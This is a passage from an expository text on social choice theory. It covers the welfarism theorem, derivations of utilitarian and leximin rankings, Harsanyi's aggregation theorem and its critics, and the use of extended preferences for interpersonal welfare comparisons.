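1. Suppose society ever sides with Ann when Ann does better in x and Ben does better in y. Since only their orders matter, it must do so in every such case.
2. Let Ann's order be x, y, z and Ben's be y, z, x. Society ranks x above y by step 1, and y above z because both of them do better in y. It must therefore rank x above z, although Ben does better in z.
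3. By independence, Ann then wins every disagreement of this kind over x and z as well. Repeating the argument with other orders extends this to every pair, so Ann is a dictator. If society ever sides with Ben, the same argument makes Ben a dictator.
4. The only remaining possibility is that society declares a tie whenever they disagree. Let Ann's order be x, y, z and Ben's be z, x, y. Both do better in x than in y, so x ranks above y. They disagree about y and z, so those tie, and x must rank above z. But they also disagree about x and z, so those should tie too, which is a contradiction.

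### The welfarism theorem

Most later results rely on a theorem that reduces ranking options to comparing lists of numbers. Hammond's *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* (1996) credits it to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and to Sen, all writing in 1977. The theorem assumes universal domain, independence and Pareto indifference, which requires two options to tie if everyone has the same welfare in both.

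Sen illustrates what the theorem implies with two cases. In the first, a tax on the rich lowers a rich person's welfare from 10 to 8 and raises a poor person's from 4 to 7. In the second, a cheerful, wealthy motorcyclist falls into a ditch and goes from 10 to 8, while a miserable pedestrian who had nothing to do with the accident enjoys the sight and goes from 4 to 7. Many people would support the tax without thinking the accident a good thing, but the three conditions rule out that combination of views.

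To see why, start with two sets of utility functions, one with the numbers for the tax and one with the numbers for the accident. By universal domain, the rule must also cover a set of utility functions that contains both groups of numbers. By independence, it must rank tax against no tax there just as it did in the first set, and accident against no accident just as it did in the second. In the combined set, everyone has the same welfare without the tax as without the accident, so by Pareto indifference those two options tie. The tax and the accident tie for the same reason. So if the tax ranks above no tax, the accident ranks above no accident. (If the two pairs have an option in common, the argument needs a detour through a third option.)

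The ranking of options can therefore depend only on their welfare vectors, which are lists with one number per person, such as (10, 4) and (8, 7). A single ranking of all possible vectors determines how the options are ranked in every decision.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, answer some of the resistance to this conclusion by using a broad idea of welfare that includes autonomy, liberty, understanding and good relationships. This handles many cases in which welfarism seems to leave out something valuable. It doesn't seem to help in the motorcyclist's case, because the pedestrian really did enjoy the accident. We could refuse to count that enjoyment, but then the numbers would no longer represent how well the pedestrian's life goes.

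Paul Samuelson argued that independence has no place in welfare economics, because it compares what a rule does with different sets of preferences. The Bergson–Samuelson function covers one set, which, he wrote, "could be any one, but it is only one". Other economists then proved similar theorems for a single set of preferences. As d'Aspremont explains, they assumed that the options are varied enough to produce every combination of welfare numbers, and that the rule treats pairs of options alike when their welfare numbers are alike. Samuelson also objected to the second assumption. He and Sen disagreed about a lot in this area, but both thought that facts other than welfare should matter.

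### What leads to the utilitarian sum

D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that if units of welfare can be compared between people but levels cannot, the utilitarian sum is the only way of ranking welfare vectors that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto, the condition that a Pareto improvement always ranks higher. Without anonymity, Ann's welfare could count for more than Ben's, and the ranking would use some form of weighted sum.

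Blackorby and colleagues give a proof that is easy to follow in the two-person case. Suppose Ann has 9 and Ben has 1 in one option, while Ann has 4 and Ben has 6 in the other, so both totals are 10. Since levels are not comparable, we can subtract 4 from both of Ann's numbers and 1 from both of Ben's without changing the ranking. The options become (5, 0) and (0, 5). These differ only in who gets the 5, so by anonymity they tie, and so do the original options. If one option has a larger total, we can lower each person's number in it until the totals match. The lowered option ties with the other, so by Pareto the option with the larger total is better.

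The crucial condition is that the ranking may not depend on levels. The worst-off person had 1 in the first option and 4 in the second, and subtracting 4 and 1 erased that difference. Anyone who cares especially about the worst off will object at exactly this step. So the theorem gives a reason to add up welfare only if we cannot tell who is worse off, or if we already think it doesn't matter. I would expect few people to be in the first position, since it is often easier to see that one person is worse off than another than to judge whose gain is larger. (John Harsanyi argued for the sum from choices under risk instead.)

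Unit comparisons between two options don't always tell us which has the higher total welfare. Suppose we know only that Ann gains more from a change than Ben loses, and that Ben loses more than Cal loses. The changes could be +5, −4 and −3, for a total of −2, or +8, −4 and −3, for a total of +1. To find out which, we need a numerical scale, and to build one we have to compare these gains and losses with those involving other options. Roberts proved that if a rule may use only the order of the gains and losses between the two options being ranked, the only non-dictatorial rule left adds up the welfare of two people with equal weights and ignores everyone else. He notes that the need for information about supposedly irrelevant options is not widely understood. The formal independence condition permits the use of this information because the condition applies only after somebody has produced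 the welfare numbers.

### What leads to leximin

One way to derive leximin uses an equity condition that Peter Hammond proposed in 1976. Suppose options x and y differ for only two people, and one of them is worse off than the other in both options. If the worse-off person prefers x and the better-off person prefers y, then x ranks at least as high as y. d'Aspremont shows that leximin is the only way of ranking welfare vectors that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and this condition.

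The result here depends almost entirely on the equity condition, which is very close to leximin for two people and ignores how much each of them stands to gain or lose. Critics usually object that leximin would reject an enormous benefit to a great many people to spare the worst-off person a barely perceptible loss. A defender might try to avoid this objection by applying leximin only to conflicts between two people and using some other rule for conflicts among more people.

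Unfortunately, the small conflicts add up to the large one. Suppose one person has a welfare level of 1 and a thousand others have 100 each. Each step lowers one of the thousand from 100 to 10 and raises the worst-off person by 0.0001. Only two people are affected and the worse-off one gains, so each step counts as an improvement under leximin for two people. After a thousand steps, the worst-off person has 1.1 and everyone else has 10. If the ranking is consistent, the whole change also counts as an improvement.

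The other route to leximin starts from which welfare comparisons we can make. If we can compare people's welfare levels but not their gains, and there are at least three people, leximin is the only way of ranking welfare vectors that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and minimal equity. Separability requires that people whose welfare is the same in both options not affect how the options rank. Minimal equity requires at least one case in which a worse-off person gains, a better-off person loses but remains better off, and the result is at least as good.

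Level comparability makes such a weak equity condition sufficient. Consider a change that raises the worse-off person from 1 to 2 and lowers the better-off person from 4 to 3. By stretching everyone's scale in the same way, we can turn the 4 into 1,000, so that the better-off person loses 997, or turn the 2 and 3 into 3.8 and 3.9, so that the loss is tiny. The rule must rank the two options the same way in each case. Together with separability, this means that the rule favours either the worse-off person in every such conflict, as in leximin, or the better-off person in every such conflict, as in leximax. Requiring the rule not to favour the better-off person in just one case is enough to exclude leximax.

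Without separability, a society could choose some other position and always favour whoever occupies it. For instance, a society that favoured the middle person would choose Z, where that person has 7, over X, with 6, and Y, with 5.

The utilitarian sum also satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and minimal equity. On this approach, the difference between the sum and leximin therefore comes entirely from which comparisons are available. D'Aspremont calls this a "disturbing conclusion". It does seem a strange account of the disagreement, since being unable to identify the worst off is not usually why utilitarians add up welfare.

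### When both levels and gains are comparable

Full comparability brings the disagreement back, because the sum and leximin both pass. So do some compromises, such as a rule that Roberts studied in 1980, which ranks options by

(1 − α) × average welfare + α × lowest welfare,

where α is between 0 and 1. With the original numbers for Ann, Ben and Cal, X comes first if α is below 1/7 and Y comes first if it is above.

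The compromise violates separability, because the welfare of someone unaffected by a choice can change which option ranks higher. Suppose α is 1/2 and Ann and Ben can have welfare levels of either (8, 2) or (4, 4). If Cal is at 1 either way, the compromise ranks (8, 2) higher, by 2.33 to 2. If Cal is at 10 either way, it ranks (4, 4) higher, by 5 to 4.33. Some people may find this acceptable, since how bad a welfare level of 2 is could depend on how others are doing.

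If we accept separability, few rules remain. Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that with full comparability, anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and minimal equity, a society of three or more people must use either leximin or a rule that agrees with the sum whenever totals differ. Eric Maskin showed in the same year that replacing minimal equity with continuity leaves only the sum. Continuity means that tiny changes in welfare cannot make the ranking jump. Leximin violates it because it ranks (1, 100) above (1, 5) but reverses the order if the first person's welfare in the first option falls from 1 to 0.999.

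Full comparability rules out prioritarianism because one of the two rescalings it permits, adding the same number to everyone's welfare, can change a prioritarian ranking. When g is the square root, Y comes first for our three people. If we add 10 to every number, X comes first with 11.79, followed by Z with 11.71 and Y with 11.62. A prioritarian who uses a power function for g therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as a poverty line.

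Blackorby and colleagues count this as an important advantage of the utilitarian sum. The advantage may be smaller than they suggest, because they also need a meaningful zero when they discuss how many people there should be. They set it at a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. If we can identify such a life, prioritarians can use it as their zero too.

Full comparability without a meaningful zero also limits how a society can respond to inequality. Roberts gives the example of a two-person society that considers (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good. If we halve all the numbers and add 5, the options become (10, 10) and (9, 12), which must also tie. If we instead double the original numbers and subtract 10, (10, 10) must tie with (6, 18). The society therefore cannot be relaxed about small inequalities and strict about large ones, even though that seems a fairly ordinary preference.

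### Partial comparability

So far we have either known how Cal's unit relates to Ann's or known nothing about it. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that many of our judgements need some comparability but not full comparability, and developed a range of assumptions between none and full. In his favourite example, the burning of Rome, we can be confident that Nero gained less than all the other Romans together lost, even if we cannot put a number on Nero's enjoyment.

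He considers every set of units that we cannot rule out, and ranks one option above another only if it has the higher total under all of them. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same unit, and one point on Cal's scale is worth k of Ann's points, where k is between 1 and 2.

| Option | Total | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 16 + k | 17 | 17.5 | 18 |
| Y | 10 + 5k | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |
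| Z | 14 + 2k | 16 | 17 | 18 |

X beats Z for every value of k below 2 and ties with it at 2, so X ranks at least as high as Z. X beats Y only if k is below 1.5, and Z beats Y only if k is below 4/3. The group therefore cannot choose between X and Y, but it can drop Z, which never has the largest total. This is useful because Z would have won a vote.

Better information gives a more complete ranking. If k lies between 1 and 1.3, the order is always X, Z, Y. But if Ben's unit, too, may be worth anything from 1 to 2 of Ann's points, X no longer always beats Z. When both units are worth 2, for example, Z totals 25 and X totals 24. With this much uncertainty, none of the three pairs has a definite ranking. If the units could be worth anything at all, one option ranks above another only if it is a Pareto improvement.

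A group that has to decide may not be satisfied with an incomplete ranking. Roberts suggests assigning probabilities to the possible units and choosing the option with the highest expected total. This ranks all the options, but it requires a judgement about how likely each unit is. If every value of k from 1 to 2 is equally likely, the expected totals are 17.5 for X, 17.5 for Y and 17 for Z, so making higher or lower values even slightly more likely would break the tie between X and Y.

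## Do choices under risk give a reason to add utilities?

Any rule that adds up welfare needs a scale for each person, and so far we have taken those scales as given. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to build such a scale from a person's choices between lotteries. The economist John Harsanyi then used their method in two arguments for adding up people's utilities, as utilitarians do. Neither argument assumes that we cannot tell who is worse off.

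### Building a scale from lotteries

Cal likes Y best, then Z, then X. To place Z between the other two, we offer Cal a choice between Z for certain and a lottery that gives Y with probability p and X otherwise. Suppose Cal is indifferent when p is 1/3. If we set the utility of X at 0 and of Y at 1, then Z has a utility of 1/3. These are Cal's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

The utility of a lottery on this scale is its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose a coin toss gives Cal either Y, with utility 1, or Z, with utility 1/3. Cal finds Z exactly as good as a one-third chance of Y, so we can replace Z with that chance. The toss then gives Cal a 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 chance of Y, so its utility is 2/3, which is also the average of 1 and 1/3.

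The method works if Cal's ranking of lotteries satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: Cal can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if Cal ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then Cal ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: if Cal prefers A to B, mixing the same chance of C into both does not change that.
- Continuity: if Cal prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other one is worse.

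Harsanyi applied these axioms to people's preferences. The philosopher John Broome applies them to how good each lottery is for a person, but the mathematics is the same.

We could have given X and Y the numbers 10 and 40, and Z would then get 20. Z is still a third of the way up, so the scale is cardinal. But we build Ann's scale from Ann's choices alone, so nothing connects it with Cal's. The position of Z also differs from the original table, where Cal's welfare was 1 in X, 2 in Z and 5 in Y, which puts Z a quarter of the way up. Much of the dispute about Harsanyi is about whether such a mismatch is possible.

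### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms and that society's ranking does too. He linked the two with a Pareto condition. In its strong form, society must be indifferent between two lotteries that are equally good for each person, and must prefer one lottery to another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. The condition is ex ante, meaning that it applies before anyone knows the lottery's outcome.

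It follows that society must rank every lottery L by a weighted sum,

a₁U₁(L) + a₂U₂(L) + … + aₙUₙ(L),

where U₁(L) is the first person's expected utility and every weight a is positive. (Harsanyi's original version required only that society be indifferent when everyone is, which leaves room for zero or negative weights.)

For two people, Ann and Ben, we can draw the proof as a graph. Each lottery is a point on the page, with Ann's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. Society's utility is the height above the page at that point.

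1. If two lotteries fall on the same point, they are equally good for Ann and for Ben. By the Pareto condition society is indifferent, so each point has just one height.
2. A coin toss between two lotteries falls halfway along the straight line between their points. Since society follows expected utility, the height there is halfway between the heights at the two ends. The same holds for other probabilities, so the height changes at a constant rate along any straight line.
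3. A surface that is straight in every direction is a flat, tilted plane, and the equation of a plane is a weighted sum plus a constant. By the Pareto condition the plane slopes upward in both Ann's direction and Ben's, so both weights are positive.

Suppose society's utility is 0 at (0, 0), 0.6 at (1, 0) and 0.4 at (0, 1), where each pair lists Ann's utility and then Ben's. A coin toss between (0.5, 0.8) and (0, 0) gives Ann and Ben the same expected utilities as a toss between (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.8), so society must value the two tosses equally. Society's utility is 0.3 at (0.5, 0) and 0.32 at (0, 0.8), so at (0.5, 0.8) it must be their sum, 0.62. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) build their whole proof on this step in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. They conclude that the adding comes mainly from the rules of probability, which society takes on when it accepts expected utility.

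The drawing assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi relied on this too, but did not state it until 1992. Later proofs do not need this assumption, but they require some linear algebra, and the weights may not be unique. For example, if Ann and Ben rank all lotteries identically, weights of 1 and 1 give the same social ranking as weights of 1.9 and 0.1.

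### The missing weights

A society that gives Ann's utility a weight of 0.99 and Ben's a weight of 0.01 satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether this is unfair to Ben, because a weight also converts one person's units of utility into another's. The same is true of the weights in Pareto's 1913 paper.

Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if they had compared different people's utilities, just as a rational person deciding under uncertainty must act as if they had assigned a probability to every possibility. That seems right, but a rational and impartial person could make many different sets of comparisons, just as a rational person could assign many different sets of probabilities.

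Sen also objected that the weights could change whenever people's utility functions did. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered this by proving a version of the theorem for social welfare functionals. If the ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities from those lotteries, the same weights must apply whatever utility functions people have. Adding anonymity then makes the weights equal. But fixed weights make sense only if the units of people's utilities are already comparable on some other basis.

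If we can compare levels of welfare, we can get equal weights more directly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk assume that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. So Ann at level w and Ben at level v is as good as Ann at v and Ben at w:

U_Ann(w) + U_Ben(v) = U_Ann(v) + U_Ben(w).

Here we have already built the weights into the units. Rearranging the equation shows that a move from w to v adds the same amount to Ann's utility as to Ben's, so we can measure both on one scale. Level comparisons led to leximin earlier, but they can't lead to it here because Harsanyi's assumptions allow only weighted sums.

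Others fix the weights by rescaling everyone's utilities, as relative utilitarianism does. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds axioms to Harsanyi's theorem for this purpose. Still others fix the weights by asking how somebody would rank being Ann in one situation against being Ben in another.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had published a different argument in 1953, which starts with an imaginary observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of society, complete with that person's tastes. It makes three assumptions:

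- One option is morally better than another exactly when this observer would prefer it.
- The observer's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- When the observer considers being Ann for certain, they rank lotteries just as Ann's own scale does, and likewise for everyone else. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance.

By the principle of acceptance, the observer's utility for being Ann must be a rescaled version of Ann's own, c + kU_Ann. For Ben it is d + mU_Ben. With an equal chance of being either, the observer's expected utility is

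½(c + kU_Ann) + ½(d + mU_Ben).

The constants c and d are the same whatever society chooses, so only the weights k and m affect the observer's ranking. This is a weighted sum again, and again nothing fixes the weights. Suppose Ann and Ben have utilities of 0.8 and 0.3 under one policy and 0.4 and 0.9 under another. Two observers can both agree with Ann about her life and with Ben about his, yet rank the policies differently. An observer with k = 2 and m = 1 prefers the first policy, by 1.9 to 1.7, while an observer with k = 1 and m = 2 prefers the second, by 2.2 to 1.4.

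Harsanyi thought that the observer reveals more about the nature of morality, while the aggregation theorem has the advantage of much weaker philosophical assumptions. The second point is important. Somebody might reasonably take a gamble with their own life that they would refuse to impose on other people, and that person will reject the observer as a model of morality. (Rawls also had people choose principles without knowing who they would be, but as *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts, he concluded that they would agree on maximin.)

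### Does utility from lotteries measure welfare?

Economists use the word "utility" for both welfare and preferences, and *Lessons from economics* warns that this leads to mistakes. Sen and the economist John Weymark accused Harsanyi of such a mistake. Harsanyi had shown that society should add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent preferences, but utilitarians want to add up welfare.

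Suppose each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare, and that society weights everyone equally.

| Option | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A utilitarian picks P. A society that follows Harsanyi's theorem picks Q, which is also what a prioritarian who uses square roots would do.

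A person with such a utility function is simply cautious. They prefer a guaranteed welfare of 4 to a coin toss for 9 or 0, because the guaranteed option has a utility of 2 and the toss has an expected utility of 1.5, even though the toss has a higher expected welfare of 4.5. Cal may be cautious too. If Cal's utility is the square root of Cal's welfare, Z is 0.335 of the way from X to Y, very close to the one third Cal reported.

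Weymark added that even the linear form of Harsanyi's result is a convention. The axioms concern only how people rank lotteries. We could therefore square everyone's expected utility and have society add up the square roots, as with a Bergson–Samuelson function, so that the rule no longer looks like a plain sum.

Harsanyi replied that if society should maximise a sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". This reply misses the point because, in the table, calling the result utilitarian hides a real disagreement about whether to choose P or Q.

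The theorem is still important because it links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. If a sure 4 is better for a person than a coin toss between 9 and 0, then an impartial society must prefer two people having 4 each to one having 9 and the other 0. If people should be neutral about risks to their welfare, society should be neutral about how welfare is distributed. Anyone who wants society to be more averse to inequality than individuals are to risk has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

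Broome completes the argument with what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. Utility and welfare must then have the same cardinal structure. He admits that the hypothesis seems implausible at first, since it implies that a coin toss between doubling your welfare and having none is just as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Given impartiality, everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and risk neutrality stands out as the only symmetrical one. This is a fairly weak reason, because a modest degree of caution could also be right for everyone.

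Broome has a better defence. He doubts that we have a clear idea of *how much* better one life is than another, apart from how we weigh them under risk. If he is right, we can use the hypothesis to define amounts of welfare. The 9, 4 and 0 in the table become 3, 2 and 0, and the utilitarian now picks Q. This works as a definition, but someone who thought the original numbers already measured welfare will say that Broome's numbers measure something else.

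Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that Harsanyi did not fail to prove an earlier, more precise utilitarian doctrine, because there was none. We all know what makes one cubic box bigger than another, but "twice as big" could refer to its edges, its faces or its volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. Harsanyi picked one of the permissible meanings, and on that meaning his argument supports a weighted form of utilitarianism.

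How far this succeeds depends on whether we have another way to measure welfare. Greaves considers a few, such as counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states or measuring neural firing, and sees no particular reason why they should track how much a change matters. But we can compare changes directly, without lotteries, as Ng did with the ant bite and the boiling water. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe how to build a complete scale from these judgements, by finding an outcome halfway between two others, then the quarter points, and so on. If people can do this consistently, Sen's question has a real answer. Most of us probably can't tell whether Z is a quarter or a third of the way up Cal's scale, though we can tell that the boiling water is much worse than the bite. So Greaves seems right about small mismatches between utility and welfare, but not about very large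 ones.

In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) assume for the sake of argument that there is an independent measure of welfare. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that each person's welfare must then have the same cardinal structure as that person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

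In the square-root case, a utilitarian must rank outcomes by a√W₁ + b√W₂ to satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. But a utilitarian also ranks outcomes by total welfare, which is 9 in (9, 0), (0, 9) and (4.5, 4.5), so all three should tie. The first two tie under the formula only if a equals b. With equal weights, (4.5, 4.5) doesn't tie with them, because its square roots add up to 4.24 and those of (9, 0) add up to 3. No weights can make the formula agree with total welfare, so a utilitarian in a society of such cautious people can't satisfy the conditions.

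This result forces utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's conditions to accept that utility measures welfare. It is less effective against Sen. If people are cautious about their welfare, the assumption that the utilitarian ranking extends to lotteries is false, and a utilitarian could respond by giving up the Pareto condition for risky choices. Greaves makes the opposite objection, that there is no determinate independent measure for the proof to be about. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that the weights may still be unequal.

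### Fair lotteries

The argument so far accepts Harsanyi's conditions, but the economist Peter Diamond rejected one of them. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, worth 1 unit of utility to either Ann or Ben, and society is indifferent about which of them gets it. Society tosses a coin and considers three policies, the third of which is possible only if a second dose might arrive.

| Policy | Heads (Ann, Ben) | Tails (Ann, Ben) | Expected utility (Ann, Ben) |
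|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Toss for it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both or neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The first two policies have the same result if the coin lands heads and equally good results if it lands tails, so the independence axiom requires society to be indifferent between them. Diamond (1967) argues in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* that tossing the coin is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. In his view, society should care about how it decides as well as how things turn out, although individuals may reasonably care only about how things turn out.

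Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists do not have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", a phrase from his article's title. He argued that, if anything, people should meet higher standards of rationality when they decide for others than when they decide for themselves. This reply begs the question against Diamond, who denies that a preference for fair chances is irrational.

A stronger reply is that if tossing the coin is always better than giving the medicine to Ann, society will never hand it over. Once the coin lands heads, society faces the same choice again, and so must toss again. Diamond's defenders can answer that Ben has already had a fair chance. But then "Ben loses after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben loses without one". If the difference affects how well Ben's life goes, we can give the fair loss a utility of 0.1, and tossing will have the higher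 expected total. If fairness matters even when it makes nobody's life better, adding up utilities leaves something out, and Diamond's objection stands.

The third policy is a problem for the Pareto condition instead. Ann and Ben each have a half chance of the medicine whether society tosses a coin for one dose or gambles on getting both doses or neither. The two policies are equally good for each of them, so the Pareto condition requires society to be indifferent. But tossing for one dose is certain to leave one person worse off than the other, while the gamble always leaves them equal. Anyone who thinks that inequality is bad in itself has a reason to prefer the gamble. They will also reject the step in the proof that treats two coin tosses as equally good because each person has the same prospects in both.

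### Relaxing the assumptions

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2026, first posted in 2025) shows exactly how much the theorem's conclusion weakens if society only roughly respects unanimous preferences. Suppose that whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y, society's utility for x is at most ε lower than its utility for y. Then some weighted sum of people's utilities, with non-negative weights and a constant added, is always within ε/2 of society's utility. The converse also holds. In well-behaved cases, such as lotteries over finitely many outcomes, the distance from society's utility to the closest such sum is exactly half the largest violation of unanimity.

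We can apply this to the medicine example. Let society's utility be 1 if both people get a dose, 0 if neither does, and 0.4 if only one does, which is slightly less than half because society dislikes inequality. Society then values "both or neither" at 0.5 and the toss at 0.4, so it violates the Pareto condition by 0.1. The closest sum gives Ann and Ben weights of one half each and is never more than 0.05 from society's utility. If society dislikes inequality enough to value the unequal outcomes at 0, the violation rises to 0.5 and the distance to 0.25.

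So among egalitarians, only mild ones are nearly utilitarian. The result becomes trivial once ε is as large as the range of society's utility. It also assumes that both individuals and society maximize expected utility, so it doesn't answer Diamond's objection.

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) drops two axioms of expected utility, completeness and continuity. People may then be unable to compare some lotteries, or may regard some goods as infinitely more important than others. The paper's theorem still represents society's ranking as a sum, though the terms may be more complicated than ordinary numbers. The additive form therefore seems to depend more on the independence axiom, which the paper keeps, than on completeness or continuity.

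*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) considers people who can't always compare lotteries, and studies the requirement that society withhold judgement whenever every individual does. Each person may have several utility functions, and ranks one lottery above another only if all of those functions rank it higher. Society must then take account of every way of picking one utility function per person, which stops it from being more decisive than its members.

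A more serious problem appears when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow, and Ben is 90% sure that it won't. They can each have a utility of 0.6 for certain, or make a bet that gives Ann 1 and Ben 0 if it rains, and the reverse if it doesn't. Each expects 0.9 from the bet, so both prefer it. But if society adds their utilities with equal weights, the bet is worth 1 whatever the weather, and the safe option is worth 1.2. Society must either override their unanimous preference for the bet or give up this way of adding.

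Earlier theorems showed that when people's beliefs differ, requiring society to satisfy the Pareto condition and maximize expected utility can lead to dictatorship. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) adds another impossibility result. One way to avoid such results is to require society to respect unanimous preferences only when people also agree on the relevant probabilities. Ann and Ben want the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather, so their agreement is a weak reason for society to endorse it.

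## How can one person's welfare be measured against another's?

If Harsanyi is right, a society should add up people's utilities, but his theorems don't fix the exchange rate between a unit of Ann's utility and a unit of Cal's. Economists and philosophers have looked for one in people's preferences about each other's lives, the structure of each person's own preferences, what people can feel, money, and people's reports of how satisfied they are. These methods rest on very different assumptions, and they don't all give the same result for Ann, Ben and Cal.

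### Choosing between lives

An extended preference is a preference between whole lives, including the tastes of the people living them. For example, you might prefer being Ann in X to being Cal in Y. Harsanyi's impartial observer has extended preferences, and Arrow used them too. They are attractive because anyone who ranks such lives has already made level comparisons. If that person also ranks lotteries over the lives, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives a single scale for everybody, which allows unit comparisons as well.

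One worry is that it makes no sense to ask whether Ann would prefer to be Cal, since she cannot be Cal. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, reply with the case of Heimson, a madman who thinks he is David Hume. Heimson can believe "I am Hume" while knowing that Heimson is not Hume, because his belief is about himself under no particular name. If Heimson can have a belief like that, Ann can have a preference like that, even while knowing that she is Ann, just as a sick person can prefer to be well. The legal scholar Matthew Adler is less optimistic about putting ourselves in other people's position, because some attributes that matter to Cal's welfare may be ones that Ann could not acquire without ceasing to be Ann. Adler would base the comparison on sympathy for Cal instead.

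A harder question is whose extended preferences to use. Harsanyi and Arrow thought that everyone's would be the same. Harsanyi argued that tastes have causes, so if two people seem to disagree about how good a life is, the description of that life must have left out what caused the tastes of the person living it. John Broome's example of Olga and Neil shows why this fails. Olga values understanding over money and would rather be an academic, while Neil would rather be a banker. We can add to the description that the banker loves banking and had an upbringing that produces that love. Olga still doesn't want that life, because her own upbringing caused her to look down on it.

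If people's extended preferences differ, somebody has to combine them into one ranking, the kind of task that Arrow proved difficult. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives to do this.

Even then there is a risk of contradiction. Suppose Olga and Neil both find enthusiasts insufferable, so within each job they would rather be the person who wishes they had the other one. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

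- Olga: Neil as an academic, Olga as an academic, Olga as a banker, Neil as a banker.
- Neil: Olga as a banker, Neil as a banker, Neil as an academic, Olga as an academic.

If welfare is getting what you prefer, Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, and Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic. But they agree that Olga the banker is better off than Neil the banker, and that Neil the academic is better off than Olga the academic. Together, these comparisons form a circle: Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic. The preferences are peculiar, but they are consistent and nobody has made a factual mistake.

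Harsanyi's principle of acceptance would prevent the circle by requiring everyone to rank Olga's possible lives as Olga does. Greaves and Lederman find no good argument that rational people must do so. Olga may think so little of bankers' tastes that, if she had them, she would want them frustrated. They conclude that a defender of extended preferences has three options, all unattractive:

- Reject acceptance. The theory can then contradict what people want for their own lives, which it was meant to respect.
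- Require that if one life is at least as good as another, every informed and rational person ranks it at least as high. This delivers acceptance, but two lives become incomparable whenever two such people have opposite preferences about them. One citizen who regards education as a curse would stop us from saying that more education makes a life better.
- Require informed preferences to match the facts about welfare exactly. Everyone then agrees, but what is better for people depends on informed preferences, which themselves depend on what is better.

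The second option might be tolerable if disagreement were rare, but disagreement won't be rare in a country of millions. Hausman (1995), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, adds an objection that applies even when people agree. Most of us would rather be Ann in X than Cal in X because we think Ann is better off there. The comparison then explains the preference, so we can't use the preference to justify the comparison.

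### Giving everyone the same range

Relative utilitarianism puts each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 before adding them up, which avoids questions about other people's lives. For Ann, Ben and Cal, it selected Z.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* argues for counting everyone's range equally by adding axioms to Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose there are three options, each best for a different person and worst for the other two, so that their rescaled utilities are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An impartial society should be indifferent between them, and a weighted sum makes them tie only if the weights are equal. Adding options X, Y and Z should not change the tie if they fall within the ranges people already have, so the weights are still equal.

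That last step requires an axiom about added options. Under the paper's axiom, the ranking must not change when the added option is, for each person separately, exactly as good as some lottery over the others. Adding an option with welfare (6, 6, 3) therefore can't change the ranking, because 6 is within Ann's range of 5 to 10, 6 is within Ben's of 5 to 7, and 3 is within Cal's of 1 to 5. The axiom doesn't apply to W, the option that made the group switch from Z to X earlier, because its welfare of (5, 0, 1) put Ben below the old bottom of his scale. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes, Arrow had noticed by 1951 that options nobody would choose can cause such a switch.

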